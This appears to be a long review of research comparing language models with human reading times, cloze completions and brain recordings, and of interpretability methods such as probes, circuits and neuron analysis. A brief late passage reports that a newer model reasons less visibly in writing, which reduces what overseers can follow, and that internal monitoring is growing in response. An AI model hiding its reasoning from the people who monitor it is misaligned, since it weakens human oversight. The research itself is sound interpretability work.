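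Oh and Schuler also trained eight models no larger than the smallest Pythia. Among the smallest of these, larger models fit reading times better, up to a model with two layers, beyond which larger models fit worse. Results from models of every size fell along one continuous curve, on which fit improves as perplexity falls, reaches a peak and then worsens. This explains how the studies from 2018 and 2020 and the later ones could all be right about the models they tested.

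The best-fitting model was still trained on about 20 times as many words as a person might read or hear before adulthood. The two-billion-token figure may not mean much in itself, since Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) argue in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* that fit peaks when a model goes through a particular change in how it uses context, which in Pythia happens to occur at around two billion tokens.

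The change involves attention heads, the separate attention computations that a Transformer runs in parallel. Early in training, some heads quickly specialise. One kind, the induction head, copies from earlier text. If "Tupelo Honey" has already appeared and "Tupelo" comes up again, the head makes "Honey" more likely. Other heads begin to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. Aoyama and Wilcox call this stretch of training a phase transition.

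They trained small versions of GPT-2 with different batch sizes, meaning different amounts of text per training step. This changed when the transition happened, and the peak in fit moved with it. In some small models both came at around 64 million tokens. The peak and the transition coincided on Dundee, Natural Stories and Provo, another eye-tracking collection, but not on a fourth collection, MECO, which has known data errors.

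This timing shows that the number two billion isn't special, but not that the transition causes the decline. Aoyama and Wilcox tested for a cause in two ways. First, they switched off attention heads one at a time in trained models and found no reliable link between how specialised a head was and how much the fit changed without it. Then they trained two-layer models with a penalty for the specialised patterns. Models discouraged from linking grammatically related words tended to end up with a better fit than ordinary ones, though in many cases the penalty didn't fully prevent the decline. Discouraging copying had mixed results. The experiments give some support to the idea that something a model learns after the transition makes it less like a reader, but they don't identify what it is.

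The decline also does not happen on every text. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese models, with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 30 billion tokens. They tested the models on three collections of eye movements from people reading Chinese.

| Text | Readers | Gain for total reading time, smallest model | Highest gain | Gain, largest model |
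|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel (GECO-CN) | 30 | 1,216 | 2,642 (largest model) | 2,642 |
| News reports (HKP) | 98 | 365 | 508 (160 million parameters) | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages (MECO) | 39 | 100 | 103 (70 million parameters) | 28 |

The gains are totals, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows. On the novel, larger models always fitted better. On the encyclopedia-style passages, the largest model lost most of its advantage over the baseline. All three tests used the same models, so the difference must come from the texts, the readers or the way the data were collected. Genre is an obvious possible explanation, but the study included only one novel, so genre can't be separated from everything else about that collection. The results also depended on the reading measure. On the news reports, the largest model fitted first fixations 42% less well than the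 smallest did, but fitted total reading time slightly better.

### Superhuman memory

In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen cite two kinds of memory to explain why a model can become a worse match for readers as it learns more.

The first is long-term memory of the training text. Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion words, about 150,000 times what a child has read or heard by the age of 12. Models also forget much less than people do, and can reproduce long passages word for word, sometimes after seeing them only a few times. In one passage from the Provo Corpus, the next word was the name of the astronomer Carrington. Llama 3's most probable continuations were names of astronomers, including the right one, while 41 people who guessed the next word gave more ordinary answers.

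Oh and Linzen suspect that the problem extends beyond facts to idioms and famous documents. They also suggest a model's guesses are too narrow. A reader who doesn't know where Presley was born may half expect any plausible city, but training rewards a model only for the probability it gives to the word that came next.

The second kind is short-term memory of the text so far, which barely fades in a Transformer. A reader of a long novel may forget a minor character whose return the model can easily predict. When a passage occurs twice in a text, large models give the words of the second copy probabilities near 1. People predict the repeated words much less well, and they speed up less than they would if they remembered the passage exactly.

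Several findings are consistent with this explanation. Larger models underestimate reading times most on names, where factual knowledge helps most. Models trained on less text fit reading times better. Some extra training on biology or physics textbooks helps a model predict how experts in those subjects read, but too much makes its predictions worse. Shortening the context a model can use often improves its fit too. The garden-path results, which Oh and Linzen also cite, support the explanation less well.

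Most of this evidence is indirect. The error analysis shows which words the models get wrong, but rare names differ from other words in many ways besides the knowledge they require. Similarly, a model trained on less text lacks more than factual knowledge. Oh and Linzen call the evidence "observational and preliminary", because ordinary texts do not vary what readers know or remember in a controlled way.

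They propose experiments to test this explanation. To test long-term memory, people would read sentences about real people and places and then answer questions about what they already knew. If the explanation is right, readers who know that Presley was born in Tupelo should slow down less on "Tupelo" than readers who don't, and a model's surprisal should fit their reading times better. To test short-term memory, people would read texts that require them to recall a list or a character's name after different amounts of intervening text.

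### Short word sequences

In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer a different explanation, based on how fast people read. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and planning an eye movement takes at least 110 milliseconds of that time. They must often start planning the next movement before the brain has finished working the previous word into the meaning of the sentence. Expectations that affect reading time would then have to rest on something quicker, such as which word tends to follow the last one or two.

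Michaelov and Levy first computed surprisal from counts of words and word sequences in six large text collections and compared it with the reading times of the 470 people in the Provo Corpus. Surprisal based on single words and word pairs generally correlated best with reading times, and longer sequences did progressively worse. They then examined three families of neural models at many points in training. The more closely a model's surprisal matched word-pair surprisal, the more closely it matched reading times, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.99 between the two kinds of match. In the Pythia models, both kinds of match peaked at about the same point in training.

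This would explain why n-gram models did better than expected in the studies from 2018 and 2020. It would also explain the two-billion-token peak, since models tend to learn the frequencies of single words first, then of pairs, then of longer sequences, before learning more complex patterns. But many things about a model change together during training, so a correlation between two of them is weak evidence that one matters to readers. At their best, neural models also matched reading times slightly better than n-gram counts did, so readers probably respond to something beyond them. Michaelov and Levy suggest that it might be simple relatedness of meaning between words.

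The Chinese results are a problem for this account. Models that were more like n-gram models matched reading times better on the news reports, as the account predicts, but worse on the novel. Zhu and colleagues found that the largest model's similarity to three-word statistics fell by the same amount on both texts, yet its fit to total reading time fell by 24% on the news reports and 3% on the novel. Genre alone is unlikely to be the reason, because Michaelov and Levy found the expected pattern among English speakers reading a novel. The word counts came from Wikipedia, so they may have been a poor match for the Chinese novel.

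The two explanations overlap, because a model that has just learned word pairs has not yet memorised many facts. Their predictions differ for a reader who knows Presley's birthplace. If superhuman memory is the problem, this reader should find "Tupelo" about as easy as a large model does. If the eyes leave the word before such knowledge can have much effect, the reader should still slow down on a rare word after "of", at least when first reading it. The experiment Oh and Linzen propose could therefore help decide between the explanations, provided it records eye movements.

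### Instruction-tuned models

Developers train instruction-tuned models to give answers that people prefer, which might also make the models more like people in other ways. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, tested 26 models on Dundee and Natural Stories. Seven were instruction-tuned, including versions of Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5. Besides surprisal, they used two measures of entropy, which is a model's uncertainty about the next word before it sees that word.

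Instruction tuning had no consistent effect on how well models fitted reading times. Tuned models fitted worse than their base models in 19 of 34 comparisons and better in the other 15. Falcon mostly improved with tuning, while GPT-3.5 fitted worse than GPT-3 in every comparison. With surprisal alone, tuned models fitted better in 8 of 14 comparisons.

Accounting for perplexity strengthens the case against instruction tuning. Tuning usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and among base models of this size, worse prediction goes with better fit to reading times, so tuned models should have fit much better. But on Dundee, for example, tuning doubled the smallest Llama 2's perplexity from 76 to 153 and reduced its fit by 13%. In 32 of the 34 cases, the tuned model's fit was worse than expected from base models of equal perplexity. Tuning therefore makes a model's predictions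 worse in ways that people's are not.

Kuribayashi and colleagues prompted models to complete each sentence with simple or complex grammar, with easy or difficult words, or as a person would, including mistakes. Prompts that suit the theory that people settle for a "good-enough" understanding of what they read improved the fit to reading times, but the prompted models still fitted worse than small base models. Asking models directly how hard each word was to process also worked less well than using their probabilities. For psychologists, access to a base model's probabilities is therefore more useful than a chatbot that can discuss reading, but many companies do not provide such access for their best models.

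### Completing sentences

People's expectations also show up in cloze answers, the words they give when asked to continue a sentence. If large models had simply become less human-like, they should be worse at matching these answers too.

Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, found the opposite. They compared Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with people's answers to the 3,085 sentence openings that Buxó-Lugo and colleagues used. Each opening had at least 100 answers. Larger models generally ranked the possible answers more like people did. For the opening "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the top five words from a model with 160 million parameters included "new" and "pest", neither of which was among people's five most common answers. The largest model's top five instead included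 "colony" and what was probably the first part of "wasp", which was one of people's five.

Even the best model did not match people closely. Its ranking had a correlation of only about 0.48 with theirs, and words that three quarters of people gave received a probability of about 1/4. The models' predictions were more spread out than people's answers, whereas Oh and Linzen suspect that models assign too much probability to factual completions. Both could be true, because many people don't know where Presley was born, while completing a sentence about bees takes common sense.

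The larger models also relied less on short word sequences. The rank correlation between a model's predictions and five-word statistics fell from 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion. For the answers people gave when completing sentences, it was 0.18. People completing a sentence have time to use the full meaning of the context, so this fits Michaelov and Levy's view that readers' eyes move on before they have done so.

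On this evidence, a larger model can be worse at predicting how long people look at words even though it is better at predicting which words they would choose. So far, the two results are hard to compare because the cloze answers come from short sentences that psychologists wrote and the reading times come from long natural texts. Much of the difference might disappear if the same people read and completed the same sentences.

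## Studies of what happens inside the models

Surprisal reduces everything a model does with a word to one number, which normally comes from the last layer. A large model has dozens of earlier layers, and each produces its own list of numbers for every word. Researchers can record all of these lists, change any of them and run the same sentence again, which neuroscientists can't do with a human reader. Everything inside an open model is visible, so it is a black box only in the sense that researchers still have to work out what the numbers represent.

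### Probes

To build a probe for part of speech, researchers run a model on sentences in which linguists have labelled every word. They save the model's activity at one layer and train a small classifier to predict each word's label from that activity. If the classifier also does well on new sentences, the activity contains information about part of speech.

A probe may also have learned the task by itself. "Dog" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that can recognise "dog" from the model's activity could memorise the label. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. They gave every word a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The model's activity shouldn't encode random labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising. Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while a simpler one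 scores 96% and 70%. The simpler probe is better evidence about the model, despite its slightly lower score on parts of speech, because it is less able to memorise.

Grammatical structure is harder to probe because it is a set of relations between words. In "The dog chased the cat", a grammatical tree links "chased" to "dog" and to "cat", and links each noun to its article. "Dog" and "cat" are therefore two links apart. Hewitt and Christopher Manning designed the structural probe, also in 2019, to look for these distances in a model's activity. It computes

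*d*(*i*, *j*) = ‖*B*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*)‖²

where *hᵢ* and *hⱼ* are the lists of numbers for two words. *B* is a table of weights that picks out some directions in the activity and ignores the rest. Training adjusts *B* until *d* comes as close as possible to the number of links between the words.

The distance is squared because of Pythagoras' theorem. If each link is a step of length 1 in a direction perpendicular to all the others, the squared straight-line distance between two words equals the number of links between them. For example, if "chased" is at (0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0) and "cat" at (0, 1), the squared distance from "dog" to "cat" is 1² + 1² = 2. Joining the words that are closest together gives a tree, which researchers can compare with the linguists' version. Hewitt and Manning recovered trees much more accurately from BERT and from ELMo, an earlier network, than from a network with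 random weights.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. For instance, BERT's activity distinguished subjects from objects, yet BERT did not use this distinction on the HANS test.

### Interventions

To find out which parts of a model contribute to a task, researchers alter some of its internal activity and watch how the output changes. If a model can no longer name a country's capital after someone sets a neuron (a single unit) to zero, that neuron may have helped it recall capitals. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that this test is crude. A neuron's activity is seldom exactly zero, so setting it to zero can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. The model may then fail for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function.

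Activation patching avoids this problem by using activity from another sentence. Researchers run the model on "The keys on the cabinet" and on "The key on the cabinet", then repeat the first run with one component's activity copied from the second. If the model now assigns a higher probability to "is" than to "are", that component carried information about whether the subject is plural.

Patching one component shows that it matters, but other components may matter too. Researchers therefore look for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that is enough to do the task. To test a circuit, they run the model on the original sentence while everything outside the circuit gets its activity from the altered sentence. The score is

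faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(altered)) / (*m*(full) − *m*(altered))

where *m* measures performance, such as the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones. If *m* is 0.6 for the full model, −0.6 when the whole model runs on the altered sentence and 0.42 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85.

Futrell and Mahowald cite probes and interventions as evidence that language models represent hierarchical structure, in forms abstract enough to transfer between languages. They accept that the structures a model represents can be wrong and that its representations don't always generalise as people's do. This is strong evidence against the view that language models contain only surface statistics, but much weaker evidence that people represent sentences in the same way.

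### Whether grammar and reasoning are separate

Hanna and colleagues used circuits to compare the organisation of models with that of the brain. Many neuroscientists believe that people have a "language network", a set of brain regions that responds to both grammar and word meaning but not to arithmetic, music or computer code, though others dispute this. In 2024 Kyle Mahowald and colleagues drew on the idea to distinguish formal competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language to reason and act in the world. They suggested that models that kept the two apart, as the brain seems to, might reason better.

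Hanna and colleagues tested whether training had already produced such a separation. Their five formal tasks included choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and giving the plural of an invented word ("one trult", "two trults"). The functional tasks included naming a country's capital and remembering which box an apple is in. They looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 for each task in each of five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Testing every connection separately would have taken too long, so they estimated each one's effect mathematically and kept the strongest.

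The circuits were small. Verb agreement needed 0.71% of a model's connections on average, and a task about the colours of objects needed 3%. Hanna and colleagues then compared circuits by two measures. The first, overlap, is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number of distinct connections in the two combined. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. The second is how faithfully one task's circuit performs the other task.

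| Pairs of different tasks | Median overlap | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on whose circuit it is |

The models have no language network if judged by overlap, since formal circuits share only a few more connections with one another than with functional circuits. The second measure gives the idea more support, because formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and an automatic grouping of the tasks put all the formal ones together. The separation was clearer when the circuits consisted of whole components or neurons instead of connections.

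Overlap is closer to the method neuroscientists use, because it measures whether the same parts are active in both tasks. But it gives vital and minor connections equal weight, so it could miss a shared mechanism. Even so, a typical formal circuit achieved only 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, so the resemblance to the brain's organisation is slight.

### Surprisal from the inner layers

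The logit lens, which Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also used, reads a next-word prediction from an inner layer. For the activity *h* at layer *l*,

*p*(next word) = softmax(LayerNorm(*hₗ*) · *W*)

*W* is the table that the model normally applies after its last layer to give every word in its vocabulary a score. LayerNorm rescales the activity first, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens can misread inner layers, so the tuned lens adds a correction for each layer. Researchers train these corrections, without human data, to bring each layer's predictions closer to the model's final output.

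In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), Kuribayashi and colleagues used both lenses to re-examine the finding that larger models fit reading times worse. They took surprisal from every layer of 21 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 14 million to 66 billion parameters. They then measured how well it fitted 15 sets of human data. Besides gaze durations and self-paced reading times, these included two slower measures:

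- In the Maze task, readers see two words at each step and must choose the one that continues the sentence. The measure is how long they take.
- The N400 is a change in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. It is larger for words that are unexpected in their context.

The table gives the average gain from adding surprisal to the baseline, multiplied by 1,000, for some of the data sets. The figures come from the logit lens and are comparable only within a row.

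| Human data | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration, Dundee | 16.5 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Maze, Natural Stories | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |
| N400, a 2007 experiment | 0.9 | 9.9 | 27.7 |
| Gaze duration, sentences from a 2010 experiment | 8.9 | 8.4 | 12.0 |

Fast measures mostly fitted the early layers best and slow measures the late ones, except in the last row. The pattern held when Kuribayashi and colleagues looked only at words that ended a sentence or clause. They could not confirm it for some other measures, such as the time readers spend on a word when they return to it.

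They then plotted the fit of each model's best layer against the model's size. Larger models often did worse with final-layer surprisal, as in earlier studies, but with the best layer they generally did at least as well as smaller models. However, larger models fitted the Maze data from Natural Stories worse whichever layer was used.

The improvement on the Dundee data came mainly from long and rare words. If the last layer gives "Presley" a probability near 1 after "Elvis" but an earlier layer gives it 1/16, the earlier layer's surprisal of 4 bits may be closer to a reader's. Early layers also make less use of context. Surprisal from deeper layers was less like that of a model based on word pairs and more like that of the largest OPT model.

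This fits Michaelov and Levy's view that reading times depend mostly on short word sequences. It also makes the paper's title seem overstated. Kuribayashi and colleagues describe the finding as smaller, cognitively plausible models "nested" within large ones. To get the human-like predictions, a researcher has to discard the later layers, which account for much of the large model's advantage in predicting text.

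### Whether choosing a layer makes a good fit too easy

The models in this study had 6 to 64 layers, and larger models usually have more. Picking each model's best layer therefore gives larger models more chances to fit well by luck. If the layers' scores were independent random draws from a normal distribution, the best of 6 would on average be about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64 about 2.3. Larger models would then seem to fit better even if size made no difference.

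The real advantage must be smaller than this, because neighbouring layers make similar predictions and their scores rise and fall together. Kuribayashi and colleagues also measured the share of inner layers that beat the best final-layer score in the same model family, which would be low if only a few layers had scored well by chance. For OPT's largest model, the share was 78% on Dundee and 85% on Natural Stories. Pythia's results were less consistent: on Dundee, 73% of the layers in the 12-billion-parameter model beat that score, but none of those in the 1-billion-parameter model did.

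Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the finding that inner layers fit reading times better than final ones. It could still explain part of the finding that larger models fit better than smaller ones, because that comparison picks the best layer and scores it on the same data. A stricter test would choose the layer on half of the text and score it on the other half, or fix the relative depth in advance, such as a quarter of the way through every model.

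Results from other languages are another reason for caution. Kuribayashi and colleagues tested five sizes of a multilingual model on gaze durations in 13 languages. The best layer was an inner one in 55 of 66 cases, but it tended to come later than in the English experiments. In several languages, larger models still fitted the gaze durations worse. The researchers suggest that multilingual models may process other languages partly through English in their middle layers.

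### Predicting reading times from the activity itself

The logit lens still reduces each layer to one number per word. *Probing for Reading Times*, the 2026 study of five languages, predicted reading times directly from the models' internal activity. Its main model, mGPT, has 24 layers and represents each word at each layer as 2,048 numbers. A regression on so many numbers can easily fit noise, so the researchers penalised large weights and tested on new data. They compared the results with those from ordinary surprisal.

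The table shows how much each predictor reduced the mean squared error, in squared milliseconds, relative to a baseline without any information from the language model.

| Data | Surprisal | Activity at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| English (Provo), first fixation | 2.3 | 17.9 |
| English (Provo), gaze duration | 40.0 | 57.2 |
| English (Provo), total reading time | 290.6 | 198.1 |
| Greek, gaze duration | 275.8 | 158.9 |
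| Hebrew, total reading time | 621.8 | 1,431.5 |
| Turkish, gaze duration | 186.9 | −14.1 |

The contrast between early measures and total reading time is clear on Provo but does not hold everywhere. In Hebrew, activity was more than twice as useful as surprisal for predicting total reading time. In Turkish, it made predictions of gaze duration worse than the baseline's. Replacing mGPT with a model trained only on Turkish made little difference.

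Where activity predicted early measures well, the best layer was usually one of the first few, where a word's activity still mostly reflects which word it is. A regression with 2,048 numbers can capture many more properties of a word than the baseline's length and frequency, including aspects of its spelling and meaning. Readers also recognise words early, but this similarity is modest and may have little to do with how a model processes sentences.

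The researchers also fitted the same regressions after shuffling the reading times between words. Errors were generally higher, so chance alone did not explain the accuracy of the real predictions. They did not run the same test on networks with random weights, which would have shown how much of the fit depends on what a model learns in training.

The study also complicates the parallel between early layers and fast responses. With the logit lens applied to mGPT, the last few layers usually fit best, even for most of the early measures. Activity from the same model fit best in the early layers. Part of this difference may come from how easily each method can extract the relevant information. The match between early layers and early reading has therefore been shown so far only for particular combinations of model, language and method, and does not yet indicate that Transformers and readers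 go through the same stages.

### Whether better models are harder to understand

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to accepting the loss of transparency that Jumelet described for the sake of better performance in areas such as medicine and criminal justice. An explanation added to a black box afterwards may describe the model incorrectly, and Rudin warns that relying on such explanations could perpetuate bad practices and harm people. The alternative is to build a model that people can read in the first place. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that a black box is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision. It also objects that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable alternative.

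The argument is most convincing where a few meaningful facts determine the answer. For example, a model that estimates the risk of a disease from age, blood pressure and smoking might be a short list of points to add up. Nobody has found a comparably readable model of language that predicts text as well as neural networks. N-gram tables are readable, but their predictions are much worse. The language models built so far therefore do show a trade-off between readability and performance, but it doesn't follow that each improvement to a neural network makes it harder to understand.

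Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, and Laura Hiscott think it largely does. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue roughly as follows:

1. Neural networks are powerful because they are complex, with countless weak interactions between their parts.
2. An explanation is useful to people only if it is short enough to grasp.
3. The connection strengths of an advanced model take up terabytes, and a short explanation of its behaviour would probably have to leave out most of the unusual cases.
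4. If a short explanation did cover everything, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model.
5. So a complete explanation that people could use is probably impossible.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that attempts to understand models through their individual parts have had poor results. In one 2021 study, the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT had a clear theme, but the theme changed when the researchers used a different set of texts. DeepMind spent months finding components involved in one task in its Chinchilla model, but these did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather without following individual molecules.

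The argument is plausible as a limit on explaining a whole model at once. It applies less to explaining one ability, since a circuit with under 1% of the connections can account for most of a model's performance on verb agreement. Futrell and Mahowald also point out that the same pessimism would apply to human language. The brain is at least as complex as a language model, yet linguists have found regularities in what it does.

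### The return to single neurons

Much of the pessimism arose because researchers kept finding single neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in an image model. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to separate a model's activity into a larger set of simpler features.

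In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped produce some of the original findings. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of these halves have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

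Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things may have responded to one idea first and to related ideas later. One neuron responded at first to the letter sequence "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one function and how much weight weak activity gets.

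The essay's result on an older image network bears more directly on the trade-off. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with changes that other engineers had devised to help deep networks learn. Nearly all the neurons in that layer then became easy to interpret.

Other studies support the basic claim about neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the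 neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, provides independent support. It examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model made "John" more likely in two seemingly unrelated contexts, one about the author of a Gospel and the other about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

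A model can have readable neurons and still be hard to understand if each prediction depends on too many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The study did not test whether the neurons had clear meanings. Together with the other findings, these results suggest that the parts of a large model may be easier to read than researchers thought, but that the explanation of any one prediction gets longer as models grow. Hendrycks and Hiscott were probably too pessimistic about the parts, but their doubts that the whole can be explained briefly still stand.

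Better performance can also make a model's reasoning harder to follow. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who rely on the written reasoning therefore see less of how the model reaches an answer. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into monitoring models' internal activity. The team has also moved away from its former main goal of breaking models down completely into understandable parts.

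None of this progress makes the models more human-like. Induction heads, which copy from earlier text, are among the best-understood mechanisms in language models. Understanding them only makes it clearer how they differ from a human reader's memory, which fades.

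## Recordings of brain activity

Brain scans give researchers thousands of numbers to compare with the thousands a language model produces for the same text, whereas reading times give only one number per word. Researchers use these comparisons to test whether models and people have similar representations.

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that lag several seconds behind the activity of nerve cells. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and typically measures all of them every two seconds, and in that time a listener may hear five or six words. Electrocorticography (ECoG) is much faster, but it requires electrodes on the surface of the brain, so the data come from a few surgical patients. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) is also fast and measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head.

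### How researchers compute a brain score

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 models with three sets of recordings. In the first, ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time. In the second, five people with ECoG electrodes read 52 eight-word sentences. In the third, five people listened to stories in an fMRI scanner. Many later studies have adopted the paper's method.

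1. The researchers keep only the voxels or electrodes in the language network, which they find by checking where sentences cause a stronger response than strings of made-up words.
2. They give the model the same text and save its activity at every layer.
3. Using 80% of the text, they fit a regression that predicts the activity of each voxel as a weighted sum of the activity of one layer's units.
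4. They use these weights to predict the voxel's activity for the other 20% and correlate the predictions with the real recordings. They do this five times, holding out a different 20% each time.
5. They take the median correlation across voxels and then across people, and divide it by the noise ceiling.
6. The model's score is that of its best layer.

Testing on held-out text matters even more here than in studies of reading times, because GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 1,600 units per layer and the larger of the two reading experiments had only 384 sentences.

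The noise ceiling accounts for random noise in the recordings, which no model could predict. To estimate it, Schrimpf and colleagues predicted one person's recordings from those of the other participants, then extrapolated to an infinitely large group of other people. For the reading data, the ceiling was a correlation of 0.32, so a model whose predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.16 scores 50%.

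The square of a correlation is the share of the variance that a prediction accounts for. A score of 100% on the reading data therefore means that the model accounts for 0.32², or about 10%, of the variance in the measurements. The other 90% is measurement noise and activity specific to one person, which can't be predicted from other people's brain recordings. The table shows the same calculation for GPT-2 XL on all three sets of recordings.

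| Recordings | Noise ceiling | Score | Raw correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading passages | 0.32 | about 100% | 0.32 | 10% |
| ECoG, reading sentences | 0.17 | about 100% | 0.17 | 3% |
| fMRI, listening to stories | 0.20 | 32% | 0.06 | 0.4% |

Dividing by the ceiling is reasonable, but it makes scores depend heavily on an estimate from a few people. If the true ceiling for the reading data were 0.40, the score of 100% would fall to 80%. Recordings from single cells in a monkey's visual cortex can have a ceiling of 0.82, so a model with a similar score there accounts for far more of the data.

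### Which abilities go with a high brain score

Schrimpf and colleagues found that models better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Scores on the GLUE tasks did not correlate with brain scores. The researchers concluded that the brain's language system, like the models, is optimised for prediction.

A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about a fifth of the variation between models. The GLUE result is also less informative than it sounds, because the researchers left each model's weights unchanged and trained only a simple readout for each task. Engineers at the time normally fine-tuned the whole model, so these were not the scores used to rank models on leaderboards. The 43 models also differed in size, design and training text all at once. Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledged that engineers had developed these designs partly because they predict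 words well, which makes it hard to separate the effect of design from that of prediction.

In *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) controlled for some of these differences by training their own models. One of their four designs was GloVe, which gives each word the same list of numbers, called a word vector, in every context. The others were an LSTM, GPT-2 and BERT, in versions with one, two or four layers. All had the same vocabulary and could be trained on the same texts. The brain data came from 51 people who listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in an fMRI scanner.

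They found no clear relationship between perplexity and brain score. The LSTMs had worse perplexity than the GPT-2 models on average but higher brain scores. Within each design, adding layers improved both measures, but the two did not always improve together during training. All of these models were small, and a relationship is harder to detect in a narrow range of models. Still, the result shows that a model with better perplexity doesn't necessarily have a higher brain score.

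Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, studied larger models and more demanding tasks. They tested 25 models from the T5 and LLaMA families, 17 of them instruction-tuned, with 77 million to 33 billion parameters. Besides MMLU, they used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks that test reasoning, language and knowledge.

| Property of the model | Correlation with brain score |
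|---|---|
| Size (logarithm of the number of parameters) | 0.95 |
| MMLU | 0.81 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, world knowledge | 0.68 |
| Error in predicting the next word | −0.54 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, all tasks | 0.38 (not significant) |
| BIG-Bench Hard, language understanding | 0.16 (not significant) |

Aw and colleagues interpret the result for MMLU as a sign that world knowledge makes a model's representations more like the brain's. But larger models usually do better on MMLU, so size could be responsible for both. A partial correlation estimates how strongly two things would be related if a third were held fixed. With *M* for MMLU, *B* for brain score and *S* for size, it is

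*r*(*M*, *B* given *S*) = (*r*(*M*, *B*) − *r*(*S*, *B*) · *r*(*S*, *M*)) / √[(1 − *r*(*S*, *B*)²)(1 − *r*(*S*, *M*)²)]

If size and MMLU had a correlation of 0.85, an invented but plausible figure, the numerator would be 0.81 − 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.0025 and the denominator about 0.16, giving a partial correlation of about 0.015. MMLU would then be practically useless for predicting brain scores among models of equal size. But the result is sensitive to the assumed correlation, since a value of 0.75 would give a partial correlation of 0.47.

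Model size alone can't explain the differences in brain scores, because some smaller instruction-tuned models scored higher than larger base models. Instruction tuning raised brain scores by an average of 6.2%. When Aw and colleagues trained a LLaMA model on the same examples without the instructions, its score also rose, but by less. Instruction tuning did not generally improve the match with reading times, which is in line with Kuribayashi and colleagues' findings.

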